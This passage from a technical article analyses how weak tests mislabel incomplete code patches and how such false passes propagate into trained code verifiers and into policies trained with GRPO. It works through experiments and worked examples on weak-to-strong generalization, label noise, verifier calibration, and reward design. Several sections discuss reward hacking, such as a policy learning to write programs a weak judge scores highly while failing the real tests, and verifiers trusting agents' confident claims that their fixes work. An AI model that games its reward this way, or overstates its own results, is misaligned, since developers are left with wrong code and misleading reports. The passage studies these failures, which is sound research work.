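This leaves out what a verifier knew before training. Most start as language models already trained on a lot of code, so they might recognise the error in Patch B even though the training data labels the patch correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on this possibility. It fine-tuned a small model on true labels, used that model to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. Weak-to-strong generalization is the paper's term for cases where the large model, the student, becomes more accurate than the small one that supervised it.

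They also trained the large model on true labels, then measured how much of the gap between the small model and this ceiling the student had closed. Across 22 language datasets, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually closed only about 10%. The reward modelling result is probably the better guide for code verifiers, because both tasks involve judging another model's output.

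The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

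Burns and colleagues then varied the type of error while holding label accuracy fixed. In an experiment on science questions, they used simple classifiers as supervisors. Each classifier used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all its mistakes. The student was barely more accurate than these supervisors. When the researchers instead randomly flipped true labels to produce the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to one supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

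Two further tests on language tasks gave similar results. Students learned the errors faster when only the longest questions had wrong labels than when the errors came from a weak model. When each prompt stated the weak label, which made copying it trivial, the share of the gap that students closed fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A modified loss that rewards a student for keeping its own confident answers raised the share from roughly 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, but it helped little on average when the label was in the prompt.

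Theorists have since tried to explain these gains. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), earlier work found that a student can beat its supervisor when it is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes, and that the gain grows with the disagreement between the two. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form of these results:

$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon)$$

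Misfit is how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder term. A verifier that disagrees with the tests may be wrong. The formula seems to imply that disagreement is good, but the proofs often assume that the student's model class contains the true answer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations from the literature, including a student with greater capacity, heavier regularisation (limits on how closely the student can fit the labels), and training that stops before the student learns the teacher's errors.

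*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the idea exact for linear students trained with squared error. A student learns the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the largest component of the teachers' error. Fine-tuning a language model is not linear, so these numbers do not carry over to code verifiers, but they agree with the science-question experiment.

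For code, then, the main question is how easily a verifier can predict what tests miss. It normally cannot see the hidden tests, which makes copying harder than in the experiment with the label in the prompt. But tests often check the example in the issue, and a verifier that reads whole runs may see the agent try that example. Code models have probably also read many real test files, so they could find typical gaps in testing easier to predict than a small language model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues have a similar concern about their own setup, that future models may be much better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models.

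### More data with the same gaps

If the verifier's training set contains 100 narrow fixes of the kind whose wrong versions usually pass, chance would move the observed pass rate by about 3 percentage points around 92%. With 10,000 of them, the error shrinks to about 0.3 points. More data makes the estimate of 92% more precise but doesn't move it towards the 40% that are correct. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that, with unlimited data, a student model that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and perform no better.

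*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit of this kind. Suppose the best classifier for the noisy labels can disagree with the best one for the true labels on a share $\varepsilon$ of examples. With two possible labels, no method that uses only noisy data can guarantee an excess error below $\varepsilon/2$, however many examples it has. If patches like B made up 10% of the data, the limit would be 5 percentage points. More data reduces error only on examples where the noisy label is still most likely to be the right one. Ordinary training that ignores the noise is close to optimal on those examples.

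This is a worst-case result, and a verifier's prior knowledge of code may let it do better. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) reaches a similar limit, proportional to the average rate of wrong labels, and concludes that learning requires either some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. Pretraining in effect supplies such assumptions, but they may not be right for a given gap in the tests.

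Additional data helps if its tests have different gaps. Suppose the tests for half of the tasks accept 90% of wrong narrow fixes, and better tests for the other half accept 10%. If the verifier cannot distinguish the two groups of tasks, the average false-pass rate is 50%, and general fixes again score higher than narrow ones, at 0.81 versus 0.68.

### Grading the verifier with the same tests

Developers normally check a verifier on held-out tasks, which it did not train on. Its accuracy will drop there if it has memorised accidental errors, which do not recur, but it will again be marked correct for any systematic error it has learned, because that error recurs in the held-out tasks.

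Two hypothetical verifiers each choose between one general fix and one narrow fix on every held-out task, where 90% of wrong narrow fixes pass the tests. The first has learned to predict test results and always picks the narrow fix, while the second judges correctness and always picks the general fix. The first verifier's choices pass the tests 92% of the time but are correct 40% of the time, and the second's pass 81% of the time and are correct 80% of the time, so a developer who relies on the held-out pass rate will keep the worse verifier.

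Noisy held-out labels aren't always this misleading. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels is also the most accurate on true ones, as long as the error rates depend only on the true class and each class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other. For example, suppose a patch's features determine whether it is correct, and every correct patch passes with probability $t = 0.95$ and every wrong one with probability $f = 0.25$. The best prediction of the test result is then also the right verdict on the patch. But the guarantee doesn't apply when some kinds of wrong patch pass far more often than others. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a statistical test which found that label errors in Clothing1M, a widely used dataset,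 depend on the individual example and not only on its class.

Burns and colleagues trained strong student models on labels from weaker models, then measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels the students closed. On their language tasks, students closed about 10 percentage points less of that gap when the researchers chose when to stop training by agreement with the weak labels instead of the true labels.

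Collecting more patches without labels would not show which verifier is better. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, teachers' labels and trained students, yet training on a given teacher's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. Only true labels can distinguish the two situations, though a modest number may be enough. In the example with the two verifiers, a person who correctly judged 50 of the patches chosen by each verifier would almost certainly see that the one with the lower test score was better.

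## Do trained code verifiers accept incomplete patches?

Trained code verifiers almost certainly accept some incomplete patches, since they learn from test results that count such patches as correct. It is hard to say how often, because the evaluations of four published verifiers (SWE-Gym's verifier, R2E-Gym's hybrid verifier, SWE-RM and R4P) all used the original tests of SWE-bench Verified, which also accept incomplete patches.

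### How the four verifiers work

Pan and colleagues trained their SWE-Gym verifier, which reads the issue, the whole run and the patch, in two ways. When they updated all of the model's weights, using the verifier to choose among eight attempts resolved 27.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the figure was 29.8%, perhaps because LoRA limits how closely the model can fit the data. The first version may have memorised wrong labels, but a model can also overfit 2,636 runs even if every label is correct.

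*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines two verifiers. The first is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the run and the patch and outputs YES or NO, much like Pan and colleagues' verifier. It was trained on successful and failed runs on R2E-Gym tasks, whose tests come from the original commits or, where a commit had none, from a model. The second is an agent that explores the project and writes ten new tests for the issue. A patch earns one point for each new test it passes, but only if no other candidate does better on the project's existing tests. The hybrid keeps only the candidates that the first verifier scores highest, then adds the two scores. Since the first verifier's score lies between 0 and 1 and the test points are whole numbers, its score only breaks ties among the remaining candidates.

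With 26 attempts per task, the model alone chose a passing patch on 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests alone did so on 43.7%. Together they reached 51.0%, so they probably make different mistakes. (A single attempt passed on 34.4% of tasks, and at least one of the 26 passed on 64.4%.)

But the testing agent can also write weak tests. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of its tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) studied a different test generator and found that, of 229 patches that passed its tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the developers' tests.

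*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) kept the YES-or-NO format but trained on about 100,000 runs instead of a few thousand. With 32 attempts per task, SWE-RM raised the resolved share on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% for the agent model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Much of the gain came from reading longer runs. At 32,000 tokens, the limit of the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym verifiers, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the runs and reached 67.4% with Qwen3-Coder-Max. At 256,000 tokens, it could score every run and reached 74.4% in the same comparison.

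Shum and colleagues labelled each run with the task's fail-to-pass tests and do not mention the pass-to-pass tests. If they left out the pass-to-pass tests, a patch that broke existing behaviour would count as a success even where the project's own tests could have caught it. They acknowledge that some labels are noisy, and they removed tasks that no run had solved, since overly strict tests are a common reason for this. Removing these tasks reduces false fails but not false passes, because a task with weak tests is easier to pass and so more likely to stay in the data. They believe that a large and varied dataset lets the verifier learn a "denoised" signal, but they did not test this, and more data would correct systematic errors only if the added tests have different gaps.

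R4P, which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, doesn't read runs at all. It receives an issue and four candidate patches, reasons about them in text, and lists the ones it judges correct. To make the training data, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each SWE-Gym task six times and labelled the patches with SWE-Gym's tests. They arranged these into 7,599 groups of four and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with reinforcement learning. If $y_i$ is the model's verdict on patch $i$ and $y_i^*$ is the test result, the reward for a group is

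$$r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_i^*]$$

or simply the share of the four verdicts that match the tests. A model that judges one patch at a time is either right or wrong, while here it can earn partial credit, which made training more stable. The comparison also provides information. In the year-parser task, Patch B's mistake (turning "05" into 1905) is easier to notice next to Patch A, which has the rule that Patch B lacks. But the tests pass both, so R4P would lose a quarter of the reward for rejecting Patch B.

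Xu and colleagues evaluated R4P on 1,340 patches that four agents had submitted for SWE-bench Verified, about half of which had passed the tests. R4P's verdicts matched the test results for 72.2% of the patches, compared with 61.9% for the model before training, 71.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. R4P judged all four patches in a group correctly 41.8% of the time, more often than any other model they tried.

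### Grades from the original tests

None of the four papers evaluates its verifier against labels more accurate than the benchmark's own. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong, and the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* reject about a fifth of passing patches.

Errors of this size could put R4P's reported accuracy off by more than the half point that separates it from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 1,340 patches, 669 had passed the tests. If 11% of those were wrong, about 74 labels would be wrong, or 5.5% of the total. R4P's true accuracy could then be anywhere from 5.5 points lower, if it accepted all of these patches, to 5.5 points higher, if it rejected them all.

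SWE-RM's gains are less likely to come entirely from wrong patches that pass the tests. Suppose 11% of Qwen3-Coder-Flash's passing patches were wrong before selection, so that a single attempt gave a correct patch on 45.9% of tasks. If selection added no correct patches, 26% of the passing patches that SWE-RM chose would have to be wrong. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, the figure is 20%. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, although Shum and colleagues didn't measure the share of wrong patches before or after selection. They also compared training recipes on the same 500 tasks they used for the final results, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new tasks.

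A better check would include patches that pass the original tests but are known to be wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) uses such a set to test Claude 5.5 models, which are general models rather than verifiers trained on test results. It labels 90 patches for Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, counting a patch as correct only if it passes both the original tests and those from *SWE-ABS*. A later recheck against written rules changed 11 of the 90 labels. Eight patches labeled wrong were actually correct, and most of these had failed because a stronger test required a detail that the issue never specified. Three patches labeled correct were wrong on inputs that neither set of tests covered. Even strengthened tests therefore need checking before they are used to grade a verifier.

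### Would better labels train a better verifier?

The most direct experiment would be to train the same verifier twice on the same patches, once with labels from weak tests and once with labels from strengthened tests, and grade both versions against carefully checked labels. None of the four papers does this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares weak and stronger tests on short programming exercises, but it trains policies, not verifiers. Someone may have run the experiment for code verifiers elsewhere, and there is a close equivalent in mathematics.

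Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained verifiers to judge solutions to maths problems. Developers usually label such solutions by checking the final answer, but this also produces false passes, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. To get better labels, the researchers first trained a large verifier on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. They then trained small verifiers on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels, which came either from final-answer checks or from the large verifier's verdict on each whole solution.

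The small verifiers trained on the large verifier's labels were noticeably better at choosing among up to 500 solutions, and labels for each step worked better still. Lightman and colleagues attribute the improvement to better labels for solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. They graded every choice by its final answer, so the verifiers with better labels did better even by this weaker standard.

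Code verifiers might not show the same gain. Bad reasoning that happens to give the right answer to one maths problem will often give a wrong answer to the next, so a verifier that learns to spot it also gets better at predicting final answers. But an incomplete patch passes whenever the tests have the same gap, so a code verifier trained on cleaner labels could choose better patches and still score lower on the benchmark. Lightman and colleagues also warn that their maths dataset may exaggerate the problem of false passes.

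### Judging the patch or the agent's account of it

A verifier that reads the whole run also reads what the agent wrote about its own work. An agent that had written Patch B and tried it on "99" might well finish by reporting that the fix works. Patch B would also pass the tests, so a verifier trained on many such runs could learn to treat confident reports as a sign of success.

Jain and colleagues tested how much their model relied on each part of its input by training new versions with some parts missing.

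| Input | Accuracy | Resolved with 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full run | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and run without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

They conclude that the verifier depends heavily on the agent's thoughts, but the figures for resolved tasks support a weaker claim. Removing the thoughts lowered the share of resolved tasks by 1.4 percentage points, or about seven of the 500 tasks, while removing the whole run lowered it by 5.2 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the rest of the run, such as the commands and their output, which can include error messages that are evidence of whether a patch works.

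They also describe a failed run on SymPy that the model scored as correct. The model gave the most attention (roughly, the weight it puts on each piece of its input) to the agent's statements that its fix worked and handled edge cases. This is only one example, and high attention doesn't prove that the statements caused the verdict. Still, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern, that verifiers that don't run the code can respond to style instead of what the code does.

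R4P never sees an agent's report, so a report can't mislead it. But when Xu and colleagues had models judge patches one at a time, the models approved many that had failed the tests. Judging four patches together reduced these mistakes. Since some verifiers accept patches that even the original tests would catch, not all of their errors come from gaps in the tests. R4P was also less accurate on patches that change few lines, and Xu and colleagues recommend withholding rewards from extremely short ones. In the year-parser task, that rule could exclude both patches, because Patch A might be only a line or two longer than Patch B.

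### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 60% fail. If a developer keeps drawing patches until one passes, the chance that it is correct is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 75\%$$

More attempts make the developer more likely to find a passing patch, but they do not change this figure. Within five attempts, the chance that at least one patch passes is 92%, made up of a 69% chance of a correct patch and a 23% chance of a wrong one.

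In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how wrong solutions that pass the tests limit what a model gains from repeated attempts. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then checked them with much larger sets of tests. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. Some weak models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts.

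Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes extra attempts less useful than in the simple example. On a hard task, 1% of an agent's patches might be correct and 4% might be false passes. Increasing the number of attempts from five to 50 would raise the chance of producing a passing patch from 23% to 92%, but on average four in five passing patches would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a benefit to each correct solution and a penalty to each accepted wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. If the penalty exceeded the benefit, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

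A trained verifier compares all the candidates instead of stopping at the first one that passes, so the 75% limit doesn't apply to it. It can do better or much worse. In the earlier example, where 30% of the agent's patches are correct and 10% are false passes, the result for a verifier that always ranks failing patches last depends on how it ranks correct patches against false passes.

| Attempts | Choice passes the tests | Correct, if correct patches rank above false passes | Correct, if the verifier can't tell them apart | Correct, if false passes rank above correct patches |
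|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 87% | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 75% | 19% |

If false passes rank higher than correct patches, the share of correct choices peaks at four attempts and then falls, because each attempt adds a chance of producing a false pass. All three verifiers score equally well when measured by the tests. The first and last cases are extremes, and a real verifier would fall between them.

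Giving a verifier more candidates to choose from can lower even the share of its choices that pass the tests. Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes chose worse as the number of candidates grew, because one failing run with a very high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly. In the same study, when SWE-Gym's verifier chose from 32 attempts, Qwen3-Coder-Flash resolved 51.2% of tasks and Qwen3-Coder-Max resolved 65.4%. Both results are slightly lower than for a single attempt, though the verifier's 32,000-token limit may be partly responsible.

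### What a well-calibrated score means

A verifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often patches succeed. For example, about 70% of patches scored 0.7 should succeed. Shum and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error. They sorted runs into ten bins by score, then averaged the gaps between each bin's average score and its success rate, weighting each bin by its number of runs. An error of 0.05 means that the scores differ from the success rates by about 5 percentage points on average.

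SWE-RM's error was 0.051 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.047 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max. SWE-Gym's verifier had errors of 0.223 and 0.283 on the same two sets of runs. The amount of training data made a large difference, as a version of SWE-RM trained on 500 examples had an error of 0.481.

Shum and colleagues define success as true correctness in their theoretical analysis, but measure it with the tests in their experiments. Suppose a verifier gives a group of patches a score of 0.9 and exactly 90% of them pass. Its measured calibration error for this group is zero. But if a fifth of the passing patches are wrong, only 72% of the group is correct, and the score is 0.18 too high. A low calibration error therefore shows that a verifier predicts test results well, but does little to show whether it detects wrong patches that pass.

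Calibration also matters much less for choosing a patch than for using the score as a reward, because the choice depends only on which patch scores highest. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successful to failed runs in the training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. When the ratio changed from 2:1 to 1:8, the calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's runs rose from 0.080 to 0.349, but the share of tasks resolved by choosing among 32 attempts fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%.

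Verifiers that improve selection by similar amounts can differ much more when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues tested two verifiers that had improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. The policy improved steadily with one, but training became unstable and collapsed with the other, whose calibration error was about three times as large. The second verifier was also worse at ranking passing runs above failing ones, and the two had been trained on different mixes of data, so the experiment doesn't isolate calibration as the cause.

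### When a verifier provides the reward

A verifier that can score any patch could also provide rewards for the many issues that have no tests. Xu and colleagues examined about 365,000 pull requests from popular Python projects and found that only 28% included changes to tests.

Shum and colleagues used SWE-RM alongside tests. If $s$ is the verifier's score, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the run is unfinished} \end{cases}$$

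A passing patch always gets a reward of at least 1 and a failing patch never gets more than 1, so the verifier can't overturn a false pass, but it can distinguish between passing patches. Suppose a policy attempts the year-parser task eight times and produces Patch A four times and Patch B four times. All eight attempts pass, so a reward from the tests alone gives no learning signal. If SWE-RM scores Patch A at 0.80 and Patch B at 0.79, the rewards are 1.80 and 1.79. Shum and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so this 0.01 gap becomes an advantage of 1 for Patch A and −1 for Patch B. If the scores were reversed, training would favour Patch B just as strongly.

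The policy trained with the combined reward reached a pass@1 of 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks. The verifier's reward alone produced faster progress at first but levelled off sooner. All these benchmarks grade with tests, so it is unclear whether the policy also wrote fewer incomplete patches.

Xu and colleagues also trained an agent without any tests, taking every reward from R4P. The agent, Mini-SE, is based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and was trained on R2E-Gym issues. Its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 percentage points to 26.2%, and using R4P to choose among 16 attempts raised the share of issues resolved to 32.8%. R4P's rewards were evidently good enough to teach the agent something useful about projects outside R4P's own training data.

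If SWE-Gym's tests often accept patches that handle only the reported case, R4P could learn that such patches are correct and then reward them on R2E-Gym issues, including ones whose tests would have rejected them. When developers use weak tests directly as rewards, each gap affects only its own task, but a verifier can apply what it learned from those gaps to every issue it scores. But if most of SWE-Gym's tests reject narrow fixes, R4P could learn to reject them even on issues whose own tests are weak or missing. Xu and colleagues could have compared R4P's rewards with R2E-Gym's test results during training, but they don't report doing so.

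They argue instead that the rewards were stable. Training did not collapse, and when they sampled R4P's verdicts 32 times, 88.8% of patches got the same verdict every time. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong, and R4P disagreed with the tests on 27.8% of its evaluation patches. If both figures cover the same patches, R4P contradicted the tests all 32 times on at least 16.6% of them (27.8% minus the 11.2% whose verdicts varied), though the tests may have been wrong in some of these cases. Where R4P was wrong every time, a majority vote over repeated verdicts wouldn't correct it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also trains policies with rewards from a model, acknowledges that its experiments with artificial noise do not represent persistent blind spots like these.

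R4P also stays fixed while the policy it rewards keeps changing, so its verdicts may become less reliable as training goes on. Xu and colleagues propose periodically recalibrating it against issues with high-quality tests, but this would correct only the mistakes those tests can catch.

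## How does reinforcement learning carry a false pass into the policy?

The tests stay the same throughout reinforcement learning, but the policy changes with every update, and so do the patches it writes. GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same task, so the effect of a false pass depends on the rest of the group. Over a whole training run, random errors mostly slow learning, but if the tests systematically accept the same kind of wrong patch, the policy can learn to write that kind of patch.

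### One group, two sets of labels

Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts for the year-parser task. Two produce the correct Patch A, two produce Patch B, which turns "05" into 1905, and four crash on "99". Half of the rollouts pass the tests, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each crash gets −1.

With true labels, only the two rollouts with Patch A would earn a reward. The mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, which gives

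$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

The gap in the tests therefore raises Patch B's advantage from −0.58 to +1, so training makes it more likely instead of less likely. It also lowers Patch A's advantage from 1.73 to 1, because passing is less unusual in the group. The advantage of the crashes falls from −0.58 to −1. Training on the tests still gets rid of crashes, and does so faster than it should, but half of the group's positive advantage goes to a wrong patch.

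On a harder task, the false passes may be the only passes. If two rollouts produce Patch B and the other six crash, each Patch B gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct patch would have received in its place. With true labels, all eight would fail and the group would not change the policy.

If every rollout passes, the tests instead give no update. The earlier group with four of Patch A and four of Patch B therefore gives none, although true labels would give Patch A +1 and Patch B −1. A group with eight of Patch B also gives no update, and its test results are identical to those of a group with eight of Patch A.

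| Group of eight | Rollout | Advantage under the tests | Advantage under true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Patch A, 2 Patch B, 4 crashes | Patch A | +1 | +1.73 |
| | Patch B | +1 | −0.58 |
| | Crash | −1 | −0.58 |
| 2 Patch B, 6 crashes | Patch B | +1.73 | 0 |
| | Crash | −0.58 | 0 |
| 4 Patch A, 4 Patch B | Patch A | 0 | +1 |
| | Patch B | 0 | −1 |

(Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which makes all the nonzero figures about 6% smaller. Without any division by the standard deviation, as in Liu and colleagues' training, Patch B would get +0.5 in the first group and +0.75 in the second.)

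Groups whose only passes are false could be common on hard tasks. If 1% of the policy's patches on a task are correct and 4% are false passes, about 8% of groups of eight patches would contain a correct patch, while 26% would contain at least one false pass and no correct patch. Most of the updates from this task would reward only wrong patches.

An update can also affect other tasks, because the same network writes every patch. A rollout's advantage applies to everything the agent did, so rewarding Patch B also rewards submitting after trying only the example in the issue. That habit would carry over to other projects more easily than the line of code that puts "19" in front of a year.

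### What random errors do in theory

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when label errors are random. Let $t$ and $f$ again be the shares of correct and wrong patches that pass. Their difference is

$$J = t - f$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. Perfect tests have $J = 1$. If wrong patches pass as often as correct ones, $J = 0$, and if they pass more often, $J$ is negative.

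The average reward is $t$ for a correct patch and $f$ for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both and divides by the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, so the average advantage of a correct patch exceeds that of a wrong patch by $J/\sigma$. Now let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes a wrong patch for a given task. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of correct patch and one kind of wrong patch, this probability changes over training time $\tau$ at the rate

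$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from $J$ and the minus sign is positive as long as the policy writes both kinds, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong patches die out. If it is negative, they take over. If it is zero, the predicted change is zero, although with a limited number of rollouts the policy would still drift at random.

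The size of $J$ affects only the speed of learning. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.25$, $J$ is 0.70. If the tests instead accept 90% of wrong patches ($f = 0.90$), $J$ falls to 0.05. The theory still predicts that the policy will end up writing only correct patches, but after far more training.

This prediction assumes that label errors are random and independent, so all wrong patches are equally likely to pass. It also assumes that the updates are small, that each one uses fresh rollouts from the current policy, and that the equation describes the average over many groups. Finally, it assumes no penalty for drifting away from the original model. With such a penalty, the policy would settle on a mix of correct and wrong patches that depends on $J$, so random errors would lower the final accuracy as well as slow learning.

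Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the problems' full tests as correct, then flipped their results at chosen rates. Each run took 1,410 steps with groups of eight, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems.

| $J$ | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Solved after training |
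|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change at $J = 0$ was 0.6 points, close to the predicted zero, and a slightly negative $J$ destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. There is weaker support for the claim that runs with noisy labels eventually catch up. They were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about this.

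False passes also harm training more than false fails do at the same $J$. The paper's equation suggests that this is because a correct program barely stands out when most of the rewards go to wrong ones. When about 87% of attempts are wrong, $\sigma$ is roughly 0.44 with the false passes and 0.19 with the false fails, so the same $J$ gives less than half the push in the first case.

Other work, such as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), also models errors as random, with separate rates for false passes and false fails, and uses this model to correct the rewards.

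### Random errors in code training

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye studied different patterns of random error. They trained several models, mainly Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on MBPP, whose exercises have three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a small penalty for giving no code. They tried four ways of corrupting 10% of the results, and drew the errors afresh each time the policy met a problem:

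- flip single test results
- flip all the results of single rollouts
- flip one test's result for every rollout in a group
- flip every result in a group

Errors shared across a group did little harm. Qwen3 8B finished with an average reward of 0.884 without errors, 0.883 when whole groups flipped, and 0.881 when one test flipped across a group. It finished at 0.863 when single rollouts flipped and 0.852 when single results flipped. Most comparisons used only one or two runs, but GLM4 9B also did worse when the errors affected rollouts separately.

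Flipping every reward in a group has a mild effect because of how GRPO computes advantages. The flip reverses the sign of each advantage but doesn't change its size. If 10% of groups are flipped, the average advantage is 0.9 minus 0.1, or 80% of the correct one, and it has the correct sign until the flip rate reaches 50%. Flipping the reward of a single rollout changes how the programs in the group compare with each other. Suppose one of eight programs is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. If an error gives one wrong program a reward of 1, the correct program's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.73, and the wrong program's advantage is also 1.73.

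Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, summarise Plesner and colleagues' result as a loss of no more than two points at error rates of up to 15%, where each error flips a whole group. Plesner and colleagues are more cautious in the current version of their paper and decline to name a general threshold. With Qwen3 8B, the average loss late in training stayed below one point at error rates up to 20%, reached about two points at 30% and exceeded eight at 40%. At 20%, however, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though $J$ was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

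None of the four patterns looks much like a gap in the tests. The test on "99" gives the right result for Patch A and for every crash, and it is wrong only about Patch B, always in the same direction. Redrawing the errors on each visit also prevents the policy from learning which wrong programs will pass. (The three original tests per exercise may have gaps of their own, but every run shared them, including the one without added errors.)

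Plesner and colleagues came closer to studying systematic error when they replaced the tests with a language model that read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a peak reward of 0.871 on the real tests, compared with 0.900 when the real tests also provided the training rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. This pattern suggests that the policy was learning to write programs that the judge scored highly even when they failed the real tests. However, there was only one run with each judge, and the smaller judge was less accurate, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the amount of error.

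### When the error rate changes with the policy

Under random error, a policy can't increase the number of false passes per wrong patch, so $f$ stays constant, but under systematic error $f$ depends on which wrong patches the policy writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) build their study, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, on this difference.

In the year-parser task, suppose a group has three of Patch A, one of Patch B and four crashes. One of the five wrong patches passes, so $f$ is 0.2 and $J$ is 0.8, which looks good. Training then gets rid of the crashes, and later groups contain, say, six of Patch A and two of Patch B. Every wrong patch now passes, so $f$ has risen to 1 and $J$ has fallen to 0, even though the tests haven't changed. Learning stops with a quarter of the patches still wrong. Rad and colleagues note that $t$ and $f$ may drift during training and that their equation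 then gives only the direction at each moment, so a good value of $J$ at the start doesn't guarantee a good result.

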